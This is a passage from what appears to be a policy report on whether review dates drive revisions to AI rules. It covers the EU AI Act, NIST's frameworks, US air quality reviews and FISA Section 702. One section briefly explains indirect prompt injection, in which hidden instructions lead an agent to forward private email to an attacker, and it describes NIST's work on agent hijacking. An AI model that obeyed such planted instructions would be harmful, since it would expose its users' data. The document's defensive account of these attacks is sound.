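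The postponement does not appear to have resulted from Article 112. The legislature did not mention the yearly review among its reasons, and the Commission published its report six months after the proposal. The reviews that Article 112 requires before 2028 would not obviously have led to a postponement, because they cover the contents of the two lists, not whether companies and regulators are ready to comply.

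### Where the ban came from

The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no ban on "nudification", the use of AI to produce nude images of real people. Around the turn of the year, people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, which caused a public scandal. Bertuzzi reported that by March, members of Parliament and national governments were pushing to add a ban to the Omnibus. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* gives much of the credit to Michael McNamara, the member responsible for steering the law through Parliament.

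The ban covers systems meant for making such images. It also covers general-purpose systems that anyone can easily use to make them, if those systems lack reasonable safeguards. A company that sells an ordinary image generator therefore has to take precautions, but it does not have to guarantee that nobody gets around them. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

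Article 112 played a small part in this. In the preamble, the legislature mentions the duty to review the bans just before it explains why a new one is necessary, but it does not cite the review's findings. By March, the Commission had also told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, the conclusion it later published. Lawmakers may therefore have benefited from the analysis before the report came out. They were already pushing for a ban, so the analysis probably did more to strengthen their case than to start it.

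The review could have done much more if it had been on time. By July 2025, the Commission had incident data that included sexual deepfakes, and several respondents to its consultation had warned about them. If it had published its analysis in August or even in the autumn, the gap would have been on record before it proposed the Omnibus in November, and the proposal could have included a ban from the start. The Commission might still have left a ban out, since it recommended no legislation even in May 2026. But it had collected the right evidence, and this part of the review failed because the Commission published too slowly.

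### Did the law learn?

Defenders of the Omnibus can point to how quickly the EU corrected a new law. The amendments took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. Legislators noticed that the Act had missed the serious harm caused by nudification apps, and they banned the apps. They also noticed that companies were about to face duties without the standards needed to meet them, and they postponed those duties. On this view, it doesn't matter that nobody followed the timetable in Article 112, because a review clause sets a minimum and the legislature is always free to act sooner. Waiting for the general review in 2029 would have delayed the ban by years.

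Critics can answer that the EU reopened the Act before finding out whether it worked. The Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties before they applied to anyone and before it had finished the first of its planned reviews. Raposo objects instead that the EU left overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. If Raposo is right, a proper evaluation might have led to a better reform than the hurried one that was possible with a deadline six days away.

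The two main changes should be judged differently. The ban did track evidence, because the legislature tightened the law in response to new evidence of harm. A scandal drew attention to the problem, but the Commission's incident data suggest that it was real and had existed for some time.

The postponement was a substantive revision that weakened the Act for 16 months in one case and 12 in the other. It responded to evidence that standards bodies, governments and the Commission were behind schedule. Nobody had found that the systems involved were safer than the legislature had thought in 2024. A delay may have been the best choice left by 2026, but it means that the people the duties were meant to protect, such as job applicants and welfare claimants, must wait longer for that protection.

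### Less evidence for the next reviews

The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties but left the dates in Article 112 alone. As a result, the people carrying out the larger reviews will have much less experience to draw on:

| Review due | Experience of uses on the high-risk list | Experience of high-risk AI in products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2028, original plan | 24 months | 12 months |
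| 2 August 2028, after the Omnibus | 8 months | None |
| 2 August 2029, original plan | 36 months | 24 months |
| 2 August 2029, after the Omnibus | 20 months | 12 months |

In the 2028 reports, the Commission must pay particular attention to the fines that countries have imposed and the standards that exist by then. Eight months is a short time for a regulator to open and finish a case, so there may be few fines to examine. The Commission could easily conclude again that it is too early to judge, and the next report on those subjects is not due until 2032. The yearly reviews for 2026 and 2027 have the same problem, because the Commission must complete both with little or no experience of the high-risk duties.

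The legislature could have avoided this by tying each review to the date the duties start to apply, for instance by requiring it two years later. Postponing the duties would then have postponed the review automatically. But repeated postponements could delay the review indefinitely, so such a clause would also need a final date.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

Some of the Act's rules depend on a training compute threshold that goes out of date even if nobody changes the law. Under Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk. The threshold became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to restrict models and to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now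 inspect AI models, block market access*.

The Commission must amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art". The Act sets no date for this, and the Commission decides when an amendment is necessary. It can therefore put off a change for years without missing a deadline.

The threshold does not appear to have changed so far. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments in September on its plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for the year.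 But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The Omnibus did not amend Article 51, and by early December there was no sign of a delegated act.

The delay is partly understandable because it is not obvious whether the threshold should be raised or lowered. The Act gives two examples of developments that might require a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and they can justify opposite changes. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because it makes large training runs cheaper and ordinary models start to pass a level that only the most advanced ones used to reach. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since a model as capable as those that worried legislators in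 2023 may now fall below the threshold.

Suppose that 10^25 was the right number in 2023, and that developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms every year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy. The right number now depends on what the threshold is for:

| Year | To cover only models near the frontier | To cover any model as capable as the 2023 frontier |
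|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 9 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The two answers differ by a factor of 729 after three years. The phrase "reflect the state of the art" supports the frontier reading, as does the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. On that reading, the threshold is now much too low. But there is a safety argument for the other reading, at least for dangers such as help with biological weapons, because a model does not become harmless when a better one appears.

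### A number that updates itself

The legislature could instead have written a formula into the Act. The simplest would multiply the threshold by a fixed factor every year. Nobody would have to remember to update it, and companies could work out years in advance which models it would cover. France and Germany would also have had less to lobby for, since the threshold would rise without a decision.

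But a formula can go out of date too. If the law tripled the threshold every year while developers' computing power only doubled, the threshold would be 3.4 times too high after three years and 7.6 times too high after five. If the aim is to cover models near the frontier, this is arguably worse than failing to update a fixed threshold. Developers have every reason to complain when an outdated fixed threshold covers too many models, but those who benefit are unlikely to object when a threshold that rises too fast exempts models that should be covered.

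A formula could follow actual developments more closely by setting the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the largest known training run. The threshold would then stay correct whether progress sped up or slowed down. However, regulators would need reliable figures from companies that often keep them secret, and one company's enormous training run could suddenly release all its competitors from their duties. A developer starting to train a model might also not know whether the threshold would cover the model by the time training finished.

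Neither formula helps much if the threshold is meant to represent a fixed level of danger, because the threshold would then have to fall as algorithms improved, and that improvement is much harder to measure than the number of operations. Tests of what a model can do would be a better guide. The Commission can supplement the threshold with other benchmarks and indicators, but LexisNexis lists the criteria for systemic risk among the work the Commission has given lower priority in 2026.

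The best arrangement for the frontier reading is probably to raise the threshold each year by a cautious amount unless the Commission adopts a different number and publishes its reasons. The threshold would then stay roughly current even if officials did nothing, instead of remaining at the number chosen in 2023. The legislature already used a similar default in the Act when it made the Commission's power to amend the threshold renew automatically every five years.

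## NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Its main general guidance on AI risks is a voluntary document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods, standards and technical guidelines. NIST does not regulate AI companies and cannot fine them.

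NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for any organisation that builds or uses AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications. Its advice comes under four headings. An organisation should decide who is responsible for AI risks (govern), work out what a system is for and whom it could harm (map), test the system (measure) and act on the results (manage). The framework sets no capability thresholds like those in AI developers' own frameworks, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept.

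Voluntary guidance can gain force later. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework was voluntary when it came out in 2014, but in 2017 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's note on a more recent NIST draft, warns that the draft could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators and for people suing a company. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks. If NIST drops a subject from its guidance, a company that ignores that subject may therefore more easily argue that it acted reasonably.

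### What NIST promised

NIST calls the framework a "living document" and promises to review its content and usefulness "regularly". A more formal review, with input from people who work on AI, "is expected to take place no later than 2028". Only the formal review has a deadline, and "is expected" is a weaker commitment than "will". NIST can complete either kind of review without changing anything. Around the time of publication, NIST wrote that it would eventually revise the framework, once people had "several years of experience" using it.

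Under the numbering rule, a major revision would produce version 2.0 and a minor one version 1.1. NIST also promised a Version Control Table that gives the number, date and description of every change. This is more than most AI companies promise, because it covers all changes, not just those the publisher thinks are important. But NIST did not define "major" or "minor", and a table entry could be as vague as the company changelogs that Zhu studied. Nobody can test the rule yet, because version 1.0 is still current.

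NIST set a much tighter schedule for the Playbook, an online companion that suggests practical steps for each of the framework's recommendations. In the framework, NIST promised to review and integrate comments on the Playbook "on a semi-annual basis", and on the Playbook's page it promises updates "approximately twice per year".

NIST does not appear to have kept this promise. According to NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), a history of the project, the first complete Playbook came out on 30 March 2023. At two updates a year, about seven more should have followed by December 2026. The history lists none up to March 2025, when NIST last edited it. NIST's *Playbook FAQ* still describes the framework as "currently in draft" and asks for a first round of comments by 29 September 2022. NIST may have made small edits to the Playbook without announcing them, but if it had been revising the Playbook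 twice a year, it would probably have updated the FAQ too.

According to a banner on both Playbook pages, NIST will update the Playbook after it has revised the framework. NIST had intended the Playbook to be "more dynamic" than the framework, which would change "from time-to-time". The Playbook's scheduled revisions are therefore suspended until NIST completes an unscheduled revision of the framework.

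### Three instructions from the White House

The three main changes to the framework and its related documents since 2023 all began with an instruction from a president, and none with a review date:

| Change | Instruction | Progress by early December 2026 | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| New advice on generative AI | President Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Published in July 2024 | Substantive and evidence-tracking |
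| Removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change | President Trump's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No public draft | Probably substantive, not evidence-tracking |
| "Super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" | President Trump's executive order, September 2026 | In use on NIST pages and in new publications | Cosmetic |

NIST's documents contain recommendations rather than the commitments found in a company's policy. This section therefore counts a change as material if an organisation that follows the recommendations would act differently because of it.

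### The generative AI profile

ChatGPT was released eight weeks before version 1.0 of the framework, too late for NIST to take much account of it. NIST later addressed generative AI in a profile, a separate document that applies the framework to one technology or sector without changing the main text.

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write guidance on managing the risks of generative AI. Werner (2024), in *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI*, dates the draft to April 2024. NIST published the final version on 26 July 2024, the 270th day. In it, NIST describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with chemical and biological weapons and confidently stated false answers, and suggests ways to manage them.

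The profile was a substantive change because an organisation that followed it would run tests that the framework alone had not suggested. It can also reasonably be called evidence-tracking, because by 2023 millions of people were using systems that behaved differently from those NIST had mostly considered, and the extra advice addressed those differences.

A president can respond to evidence too, so the fact that a president ordered the work doesn't count against this. NIST had also set up a public working group on generative AI four months before the order, and might well have produced something similar without it. The order's main contribution was probably the deadline. The president had authority over NIST and set a definite date, which NIST met. The Playbook's twice-yearly schedule, which NIST had set for itself, had none of these advantages.

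Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the profile outlived it. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offers the document.

### The order to delete three subjects

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 actions. One is for NIST to revise the framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

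The administration justified this on grounds of free speech. It argued that because AI will affect how people learn, work and follow the news, the government should not push developers to build particular political opinions into their systems. Someone who agrees might add that people dispute what counts as misinformation, and that a federal agency that lists it as a risk encourages companies to suppress lawful opinions. Deciding which harms belong in national guidance is also partly a question of values, so a new government is entitled to choose differently than NIST did in 2023.

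This is a serious argument about what the framework should be for, but it does not rest on new evidence about AI. The administration did not cite a finding that AI systems had become less likely to spread false claims or treat some groups unfairly. The instruction resembles OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months earlier in this respect.

Whether the revision will be substantive depends on how broadly NIST interprets the instruction. The framework recommends that organisations give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risks. NIST will presumably have to remove this recommendation. Even on its own, that would be a modest material change, because an organisation that follows the framework might then choose its risk team differently.

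A much bigger question is whether NIST will keep the section on fairness and harmful bias, one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, because the instruction does not mention bias. If NIST treats bias as part of diversity and removes the section, the bank that screens loan applications would lose the advice to check whether its system discriminates against some applicants, although laws against discrimination in lending would still apply. The generative AI profile raises the same problem, because its twelve risks include harmful bias, environmental effects and damage to the integrity of information. The Action Plan names only the framework, so NIST could leave the profile as it is, but the two documents would then be inconsistent about which risks matter.

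### Is there a revised draft?

By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction, NIST did not appear to have published a revised framework. NIST says on the page for the framework's *Executive Summary* that a revised version is in progress. In March 2026 slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead" as an example of work to "advance Administration priorities in high-priority domains".

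This is slow compared with the original project. NIST asked for ideas in July 2021, published a concept paper less than five months later and a first draft after eight months, and released version 1.0 after 18 months. Deleting three subjects should take less time than writing a new framework. NIST may have been busy, since the Action Plan names it in more than 25 actions. It may also be revising much more than the White House asked for.

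The scale of the revision will determine whether it fulfils NIST's promise of a formal review by 2028. If NIST publishes a draft, asks for public comments and considers what users have learned since 2023, it will have held that review early. If it publishes only the deletions and consults no one, the review will still be due. The notice about the revision repeats the promise to review the framework "regularly" but leaves out the 2028 date, which is still in the framework.

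### From AI to SI

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) is an executive order of 29 September. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, traces it to July 2025, when Trump said at the launch of the Action Plan that he disliked the word "artificial". The order directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and not to acknowledge the old terms. Its stated reason is that official language should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" and the opportunities it creates.

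The administration is right that AI has become far more capable, so its reason for the order has a real basis. But the revision is clearly cosmetic, because it changes nothing that anyone has to do. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so "super intelligence" covers exactly the same systems as before. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents.

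The order could still lead to a substantive change. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to existing laws. If Congress adopted a definition narrower than the current definition of AI, some ordinary AI systems might no longer fall under duties that apply to them now.

NIST replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" quickly but incompletely. Its old topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the day after the order, but still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under that name. In November, NIST published a report on a workshop about "SI incident management", which it had held in May, when the technology was still called AI. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), an October notice about a guide to technology risks in general, lists "super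 intelligence" alongside privacy and supply chains.

Once a revised version of the framework appears, a redline against version 1.0 will probably mark every place where the renaming has changed "AI" to "SI". This will make it harder to find the few edits that matter, such as a deleted recommendation on diversity. NIST's promised Version Control Table could solve this if it lists the renaming separately from other changes.

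### A catalogue of attacks

NIST handles another AI document quite differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* is a catalogue of ways to attack AI systems and of defences against them. An attacker might, for example, corrupt the data that a model learns from, alter a stop sign so that a car misreads it, or get a model to reveal private information. The catalogue is voluntary too, but NIST reissues it in editions named after years:

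| Version | Date |
|---|---|
| Draft of a predecessor | Under review by December 2020 |
| First draft of the current series | 8 March 2023 |
| 2023 edition | January 2024 |
| 2025 edition | March 2025 |
| Draft of the 2026 edition | 9 November 2026 |

An archived page of NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, gives the date of the predecessor, and *NIST opens lengthy comment period on developing AI security-related taxonomy and terminology* (Mitchell, 2023) gives the date of the 2023 draft. Comments on the 2026 draft are due by 18 December.

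NIST put a review schedule at the front of its AI Risk Management Framework, but the front of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) gives no date for the next edition. That report has still gone through two finished editions and a new draft, while the framework has stayed at version 1.0.

The index of the 2025 version, which was updated in 2026, lists 15 kinds of attack on predictive AI (systems that classify things or make forecasts) and 13 on generative AI. One of the most important is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will later read. The 2025 version has no separate list for agents, which use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks, and its section on their security takes up less than a page.

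The 2026 draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and includes a new index for them, according to NIST's announcement (NIST, 2026). This focus makes sense because a successful prompt injection does more damage through an agent than through a chatbot. A chatbot that reads a malicious document may give a bad answer, but an agent with access to someone's email might forward private messages to the attacker.

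NIST had meanwhile gathered a good deal of evidence on agents. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files and tested whether attackers could hijack agents working there. It also built a system that automatically searches for stronger attacks, because standard security tests often make models look more robust than they are. It received around 400 submissions when it asked the public about agent security.

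The 2026 draft is the best example among NIST's AI documents of a revision that tracks new evidence. NIST says it drew on a literature review, talks with experts and its own research, but it does not say which findings led it to focus on agents. The draft also contains cosmetic changes. Its abstract is nearly the same as the 2025 edition's, with "SI systems" in place of "AI systems", and "artificial intelligence" is still the first keyword.

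Even this catalogue is not updated very quickly. NIST published its first agent hijacking experiments in January 2025. The edition released two months later gave agents less than a page, and the draft with an index of attacks on agents came 22 months after the experiments. If AI capabilities double every six months, they grew almost 13-fold in those 22 months.

### Why the catalogue follows evidence more easily

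This is partly because researchers can demonstrate an attack. Once someone has shown that hidden instructions in an email can take over an agent, there is little reason to leave the attack out of the catalogue. But more experiments would not settle whether misinformation belongs in a risk framework.

NIST also writes the two documents differently. For the framework, it sought agreement from industry, researchers and others through several rounds of comments and three workshops. The catalogue has a few named authors who work in the field. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the 2026 draft, has five authors, all of whom had worked on the 2025 edition and three of whom come from outside NIST. A small group that already follows the research can add a new attack without needing agreement from the whole industry.

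A new entry also creates little work for readers. An organisation may have spent years arranging its procedures around the framework, so every major revision gives it extra work. A company that does not use agents can skip the new index.

Putting the year in the title helps too. Anyone who picks up a "2025" edition in 2028 can see that it is probably out of date, which they couldn't tell from "version 1.0". NIST also keeps a public record of corrections between editions. It posted a corrected file of the report by Vassilev and colleagues within weeks of publication, and in June 2025 it recorded an error on one of the index pages, to be fixed in a future revision.

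The framework doesn't need to change as often as a list of known attacks, because its advice is deliberately general. Such a list is incomplete as soon as someone invents another attack, but "Decide who is responsible for AI risks" is still as sound as it was in 2023. NIST can add detail through profiles, and in April 2026 it proposed one for critical infrastructure. Counting only version numbers therefore understates NIST's activity.

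In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that it said supports a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach to AI security (NIST, 2026). Organisations applying this approach would look to the Playbook for practical steps, but NIST has postponed work on the Playbook until the framework is finished.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is a closer comparison because it is also a general, voluntary guide to managing risk, and it has gone through two full revisions:

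| Version | Date | Months since last version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2014 | – | Five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond, recover |
| 1.1 | April 2018 | 50 | More on risks from suppliers; advice on self-assessment |
| 2.0 | February 2024 | 70 | New "govern" function; scope extended beyond critical infrastructure |

President Obama ordered the first version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework in February 2013 and gave NIST a year to produce it. NIST again met a president's deadline to the day. The order set no date for later revisions but told NIST to review and update the framework as necessary, taking into account changes in technology, changes in cyber risks and the experience of the companies using it. The order thus named the kinds of information a review should consider, which Kolt and colleagues found missing from AI rules.

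Both revisions were substantive. Version 1.1 added recommendations on checking suppliers, for instance, and version 2.0 expanded the responsibilities of an organisation's leaders. The revisions probably tracked evidence in a broad sense, because NIST based them on comments and workshops in which users described what had and hadn't worked. The advice on suppliers also proved well judged. It came more than two years before the discovery of the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers reached thousands of organisations through a software supplier's update. Connecting either revision to a particular finding is harder.

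The Cybersecurity Framework has also had an easier time politically. NIST wrote it under Obama and revised it under Trump and Biden, and the second Trump administration has left it in place. Most people, whatever their politics, want to keep hackers out of power stations. In October 2026, NIST (2026) was still reorganising other publications to match version 2.0, including a security handbook for executives that had not been revised since it was published in 2006.

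NIST is now extending its Cybersecurity Framework to AI through a profile, as it did when it extended its AI framework to generative models. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, applies version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems and to the use of AI in cyber defence. The draft appeared 22 months after version 2.0, whereas the framework's two full revisions took 50 and 70 months. For a technology that changes quickly, profiles are a more promising way to bring in new evidence than full revisions, provided that NIST updates the profiles too.

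A formal review at the end of 2028 would come 71 months after version 1.0 of the AI framework. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework had no review date, and the longest gap between its versions was 70 months. NIST therefore promised to review its AI guidance no faster than it had already been revising its cybersecurity guidance. If AI capabilities double every six months, they would grow about 3,600-fold in 71 months.

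## What review dates did in older laws

NIST's formal review may not happen until 2028, and most other review dates in AI policy have passed at most once. Some older laws have much longer records. The US Clean Air Act has required a review of air quality standards every five years since 1977, the EU routinely writes review clauses into its legislation, and Section 702, a US surveillance power, expires unless Congress renews it.

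### How the United States reviews air quality limits

Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits six common pollutants. The limit on fine particles, or PM2.5, has been among the most contested. PM2.5 particles are at most 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. The main limit is an annual average, measured in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

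Congress amended the Act in 1977 to require a "thorough review" of every limit, and of the science behind it, by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. The D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these limits, sets out the process:

1. EPA staff write a science assessment, which must reflect the latest knowledge of the pollutant's effects.
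2. An independent committee of experts reviews the science and the limits, and recommends any changes about a year before the EPA's own deadline.
3. The head of the EPA, called the Administrator, proposes a decision, takes public comments and sets the limit at the level needed to protect public health "with an adequate margin of safety". The Administrator may not consider the cost, and must explain any important departure from the committee's advice.
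4. Opponents can challenge the decision in court. The judges defer to the EPA on scientific questions but can strike down a decision that it has not reasonably explained.

The Administrator therefore makes the decision after other people have assessed the evidence, and disagreements between them are public. An Administrator can reject the committee's advice but must give a written reason, which a court may later examine.

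### Late reviews and the lawsuits that followed

The table shows when the EPA published its fine-particle decisions in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The first gap starts in July 1987, when the EPA last revised its limits for larger particles.

| Decision | Months since the last scheduled review | Months beyond five years | Annual limit (µg/m³) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
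| July 1997 | 120 | 60 | 15 | First limits for fine particles |
| October 2006 | 111 | 51 | 15 | Annual limit kept, daily limit cut from 65 to 35 |
| January 2013 | 75 | 15 | 12 | Annual limit tightened |
| December 2020 | 95 | 35 | 12 | All limits kept |
| March 2024 | 39 (unscheduled) | – | 9 | Annual limit tightened |

Every scheduled review took more than five years, and the average was just over eight. Under the Act's schedule, which runs from the end of 1980, the 2020 decision was 13 days early, but only because the EPA had let the 2015 date pass without a decision. The next thorough review was due in December 2025, whether counted from the 2020 decision or from 1980, and the EPA does not appear to have completed it.

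The dates still mattered, because the Act lets citizens sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty. By the early 1990s the agency was overdue in reviewing its particle limits, and the American Lung Association, a health charity, took it to court. In American Lung Association v. Browner (1994), a federal judge in Arizona ordered the EPA to finish the review, which produced the 1997 limits. Health and environmental groups sued again in 2003, and the settlement set the timetable for the 2006 decision. When the next date passed in October 2011, states and health groups sued again. The EPA signed the 12 µg/m³ limit on 14 December 2012, the deadline it had agreed to in settling that case.

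These lawsuits forced the EPA to decide but left the outcome to the agency. In 2006 the advisory committee recommended an annual limit of 13 to 14 µg/m³, but the EPA kept 15. Opponents then had to sue over the agency's reasoning. In American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back to the EPA because it had not adequately explained why 15 was low enough. The next review cut the limit to 12.

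The earlier suits were possible only because the law set a definite date. Elsewhere in the Clean Air Act, Congress told the EPA to review its scientific criteria "from time to time". In the 2026 case, the D.C. Circuit cited another court's view that the same phrase in the Clean Water Act suggests the EPA may choose when to act.

### Why the limit stayed in 2020 and fell in 2024

In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA completed a scheduled review and kept the annual limit on fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic meter. Some members of its advisory committee thought the evidence linking the particles to death and serious illness was still too uncertain. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the air already met the limit. The Administrator agreed with the first group and noted that the average concentration across the studies was 13.5, above the existing limit.

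Whether or not the EPA was right to change nothing, its review was much more informative than a company's private review. The EPA had published its evidence and reasons, so opponents knew what to challenge, and several groups promptly sued.

President Biden took office a month later and ordered the EPA to reconsider the limit. The agency wrote a supplement to the previous science assessment rather than repeating the whole assessment. The supplement concentrated on studies published after the previous assessment's cut-off that could affect the decision (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). This time the whole committee agreed that 12 was too high. Most members recommended a limit of 8 to 10 and the rest 10 to 11, and the EPA chose 9.

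The new studies may not fully explain why the committee changed its mind, since an advisory body's independence depends on how its members are appointed. In 2018 the first Trump administration dismissed the panel of particle specialists who usually assisted the committee, and in 2021 the Biden administration replaced the committee's members.

The 2024 decision is still a reasonable example of a revision that tracked new evidence, because the EPA identified new studies, submitted them to expert review and moved the limit in the direction they supported. But a new president, rather than the five-year review date, prompted the revision, fairly soon after a scheduled review had reached the opposite conclusion.

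Industry groups argued that the EPA could not revise a limit between scheduled dates without another thorough review. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in June 2026. It called the five-year review an "action-forcing device" to stop the limits from falling too far behind the science, and reasoned that requiring the full procedure for every revision would prevent the EPA from responding promptly. The date is a deadline for the review, and the agency can act sooner on a narrower body of evidence.

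By then the second Trump administration had changed sides. It first told the court that it intended to write a replacement rule, then in November 2025 asked the judges to strike down the 2024 limit. Vargas points out that such a ruling would have spared the EPA the public procedure for repealing a rule. The court refused, so a government that wants a weaker limit still has to justify it.

The ruling may also help it do so. Brittany Pemberton, a lawyer at the law firm Bracewell, says the present EPA now knows it can reopen the limit early without a thorough review (Bracewell, 2026). The agency would still need a reasoned case based on public health.

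Jones (2026), in *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, reports that the 9 µg/m³ limit remained in place in November 2026. Kentucky's Attorney General has filed and published a petition asking the Supreme Court to review the decision. The EPA has yet to name the areas that exceed the limit, after which states with such areas must plan how to clean up their air. In April, health groups and states sued over the delay, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026) reports that a federal court in California set a deadline of 6 February 2027. Silva (2026) also covers the order in *EPA violated key soot standard in Clean Air Act, court rules*. If the EPA meets the deadline, it will name the areas five years and eight months after it announced that the old limit might be inadequate.

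### Keeping track of review clauses in the EU

The EU uses review clauses across its legislation, not only in Article 112 of the AI Act. *EU Review Clauses in Need of Review?* (Weber, 2017) analysed them as part of "better lawmaking", the EU's effort to base its laws on evidence of how well they work.

Review dates are easy to miss because there are so many laws, and each may contain several. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS) therefore publishes a list of review clauses. According to EPRS (2024), the list has appeared periodically since 2014 and helps Parliament check whether the European Commission is meeting its reporting duties. The ninth edition covers every review clause in legislation adopted between January 2022 and September 2024, including the AI Act.

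This safeguard is useful and takes little effort. Nobody has to rely on the Commission to announce that it is late, and anyone preparing an amendment can see which reviews should already exist. No official body keeps a comparable list of AI companies' promised reviews. The Midas Project, a volunteer watchdog, happened to notice when xAI missed its date, but it could stop watching at any time.

But a list cannot force the Commission to act. The nine-month delay to the AI Act's first yearly review showed that the Commission can miss a date Parliament knows about without any obvious penalty. Under the EU treaties, national governments and other EU institutions can sue the Commission for failing to act, but ordinary citizens rarely can.

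A lawsuit over a missed deadline can succeed. EU legislators gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides, such as disinfectants and insecticides. The Commission missed the date, and Sweden sued with the support of Parliament and the Council. In Sweden v Commission (2015), the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

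That was a duty to adopt a rule, which is easier to enforce than a duty to review one because a court can readily tell whether a rule exists. If the Commission had instead been required to report on whether new criteria were necessary, it could have satisfied the court by concluding that they were not.

### A surveillance power with an expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US telephone and internet companies without a separate court order for each target. This includes messages between those targets and Americans. The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the collected data for an American's communications.

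Congress created the power in 2008 with an expiry date, and has included a new one in every renewal. Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) finds that these renewals have generally been how Congress amends the law. The dates and results are as follows:

| Expiry date | What Congress did | Next expiry date | Changes to the law |
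|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed it the day before | 31 December 2017 | None of substance |
| 31 December 2017 | Extended it for under three weeks, then renewed it | 31 December 2023 | New rules on searching the data and limits on the FBI |
| 31 December 2023 | Extended it through the annual defence bill | 19 April 2024 | Extension only |
| 19 April 2024 | Renewed it just after the deadline | 20 April 2026 | Extensive, in both directions |
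| 20 April 2026 | Extended it twice, first by ten days | 12 June 2026 | Extension only |
| 12 June 2026 | Did not renew it | – | Section 702 lapsed |

Citizens for Renewing America's *FACT SHEET* describes the extension through the defence bill. Guariglia's *Keep Pushing* (2026) and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, cover the two extensions in spring 2026.

Expiry dates therefore brought both reform and short extensions. The reforms came because the government badly wanted to keep the power and needed Congress to pass a bill to do so. Members who objected to the FBI's searches could withhold their votes until the bill limited those searches. Several rival bills were under consideration in April 2024, and the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* notes that they combined a later expiry date with numerous reforms. Without an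 expiry date, the objectors would have needed a majority to change anything, and the government could have kept the old law just by blocking them.

### What the 2024 renewal changed

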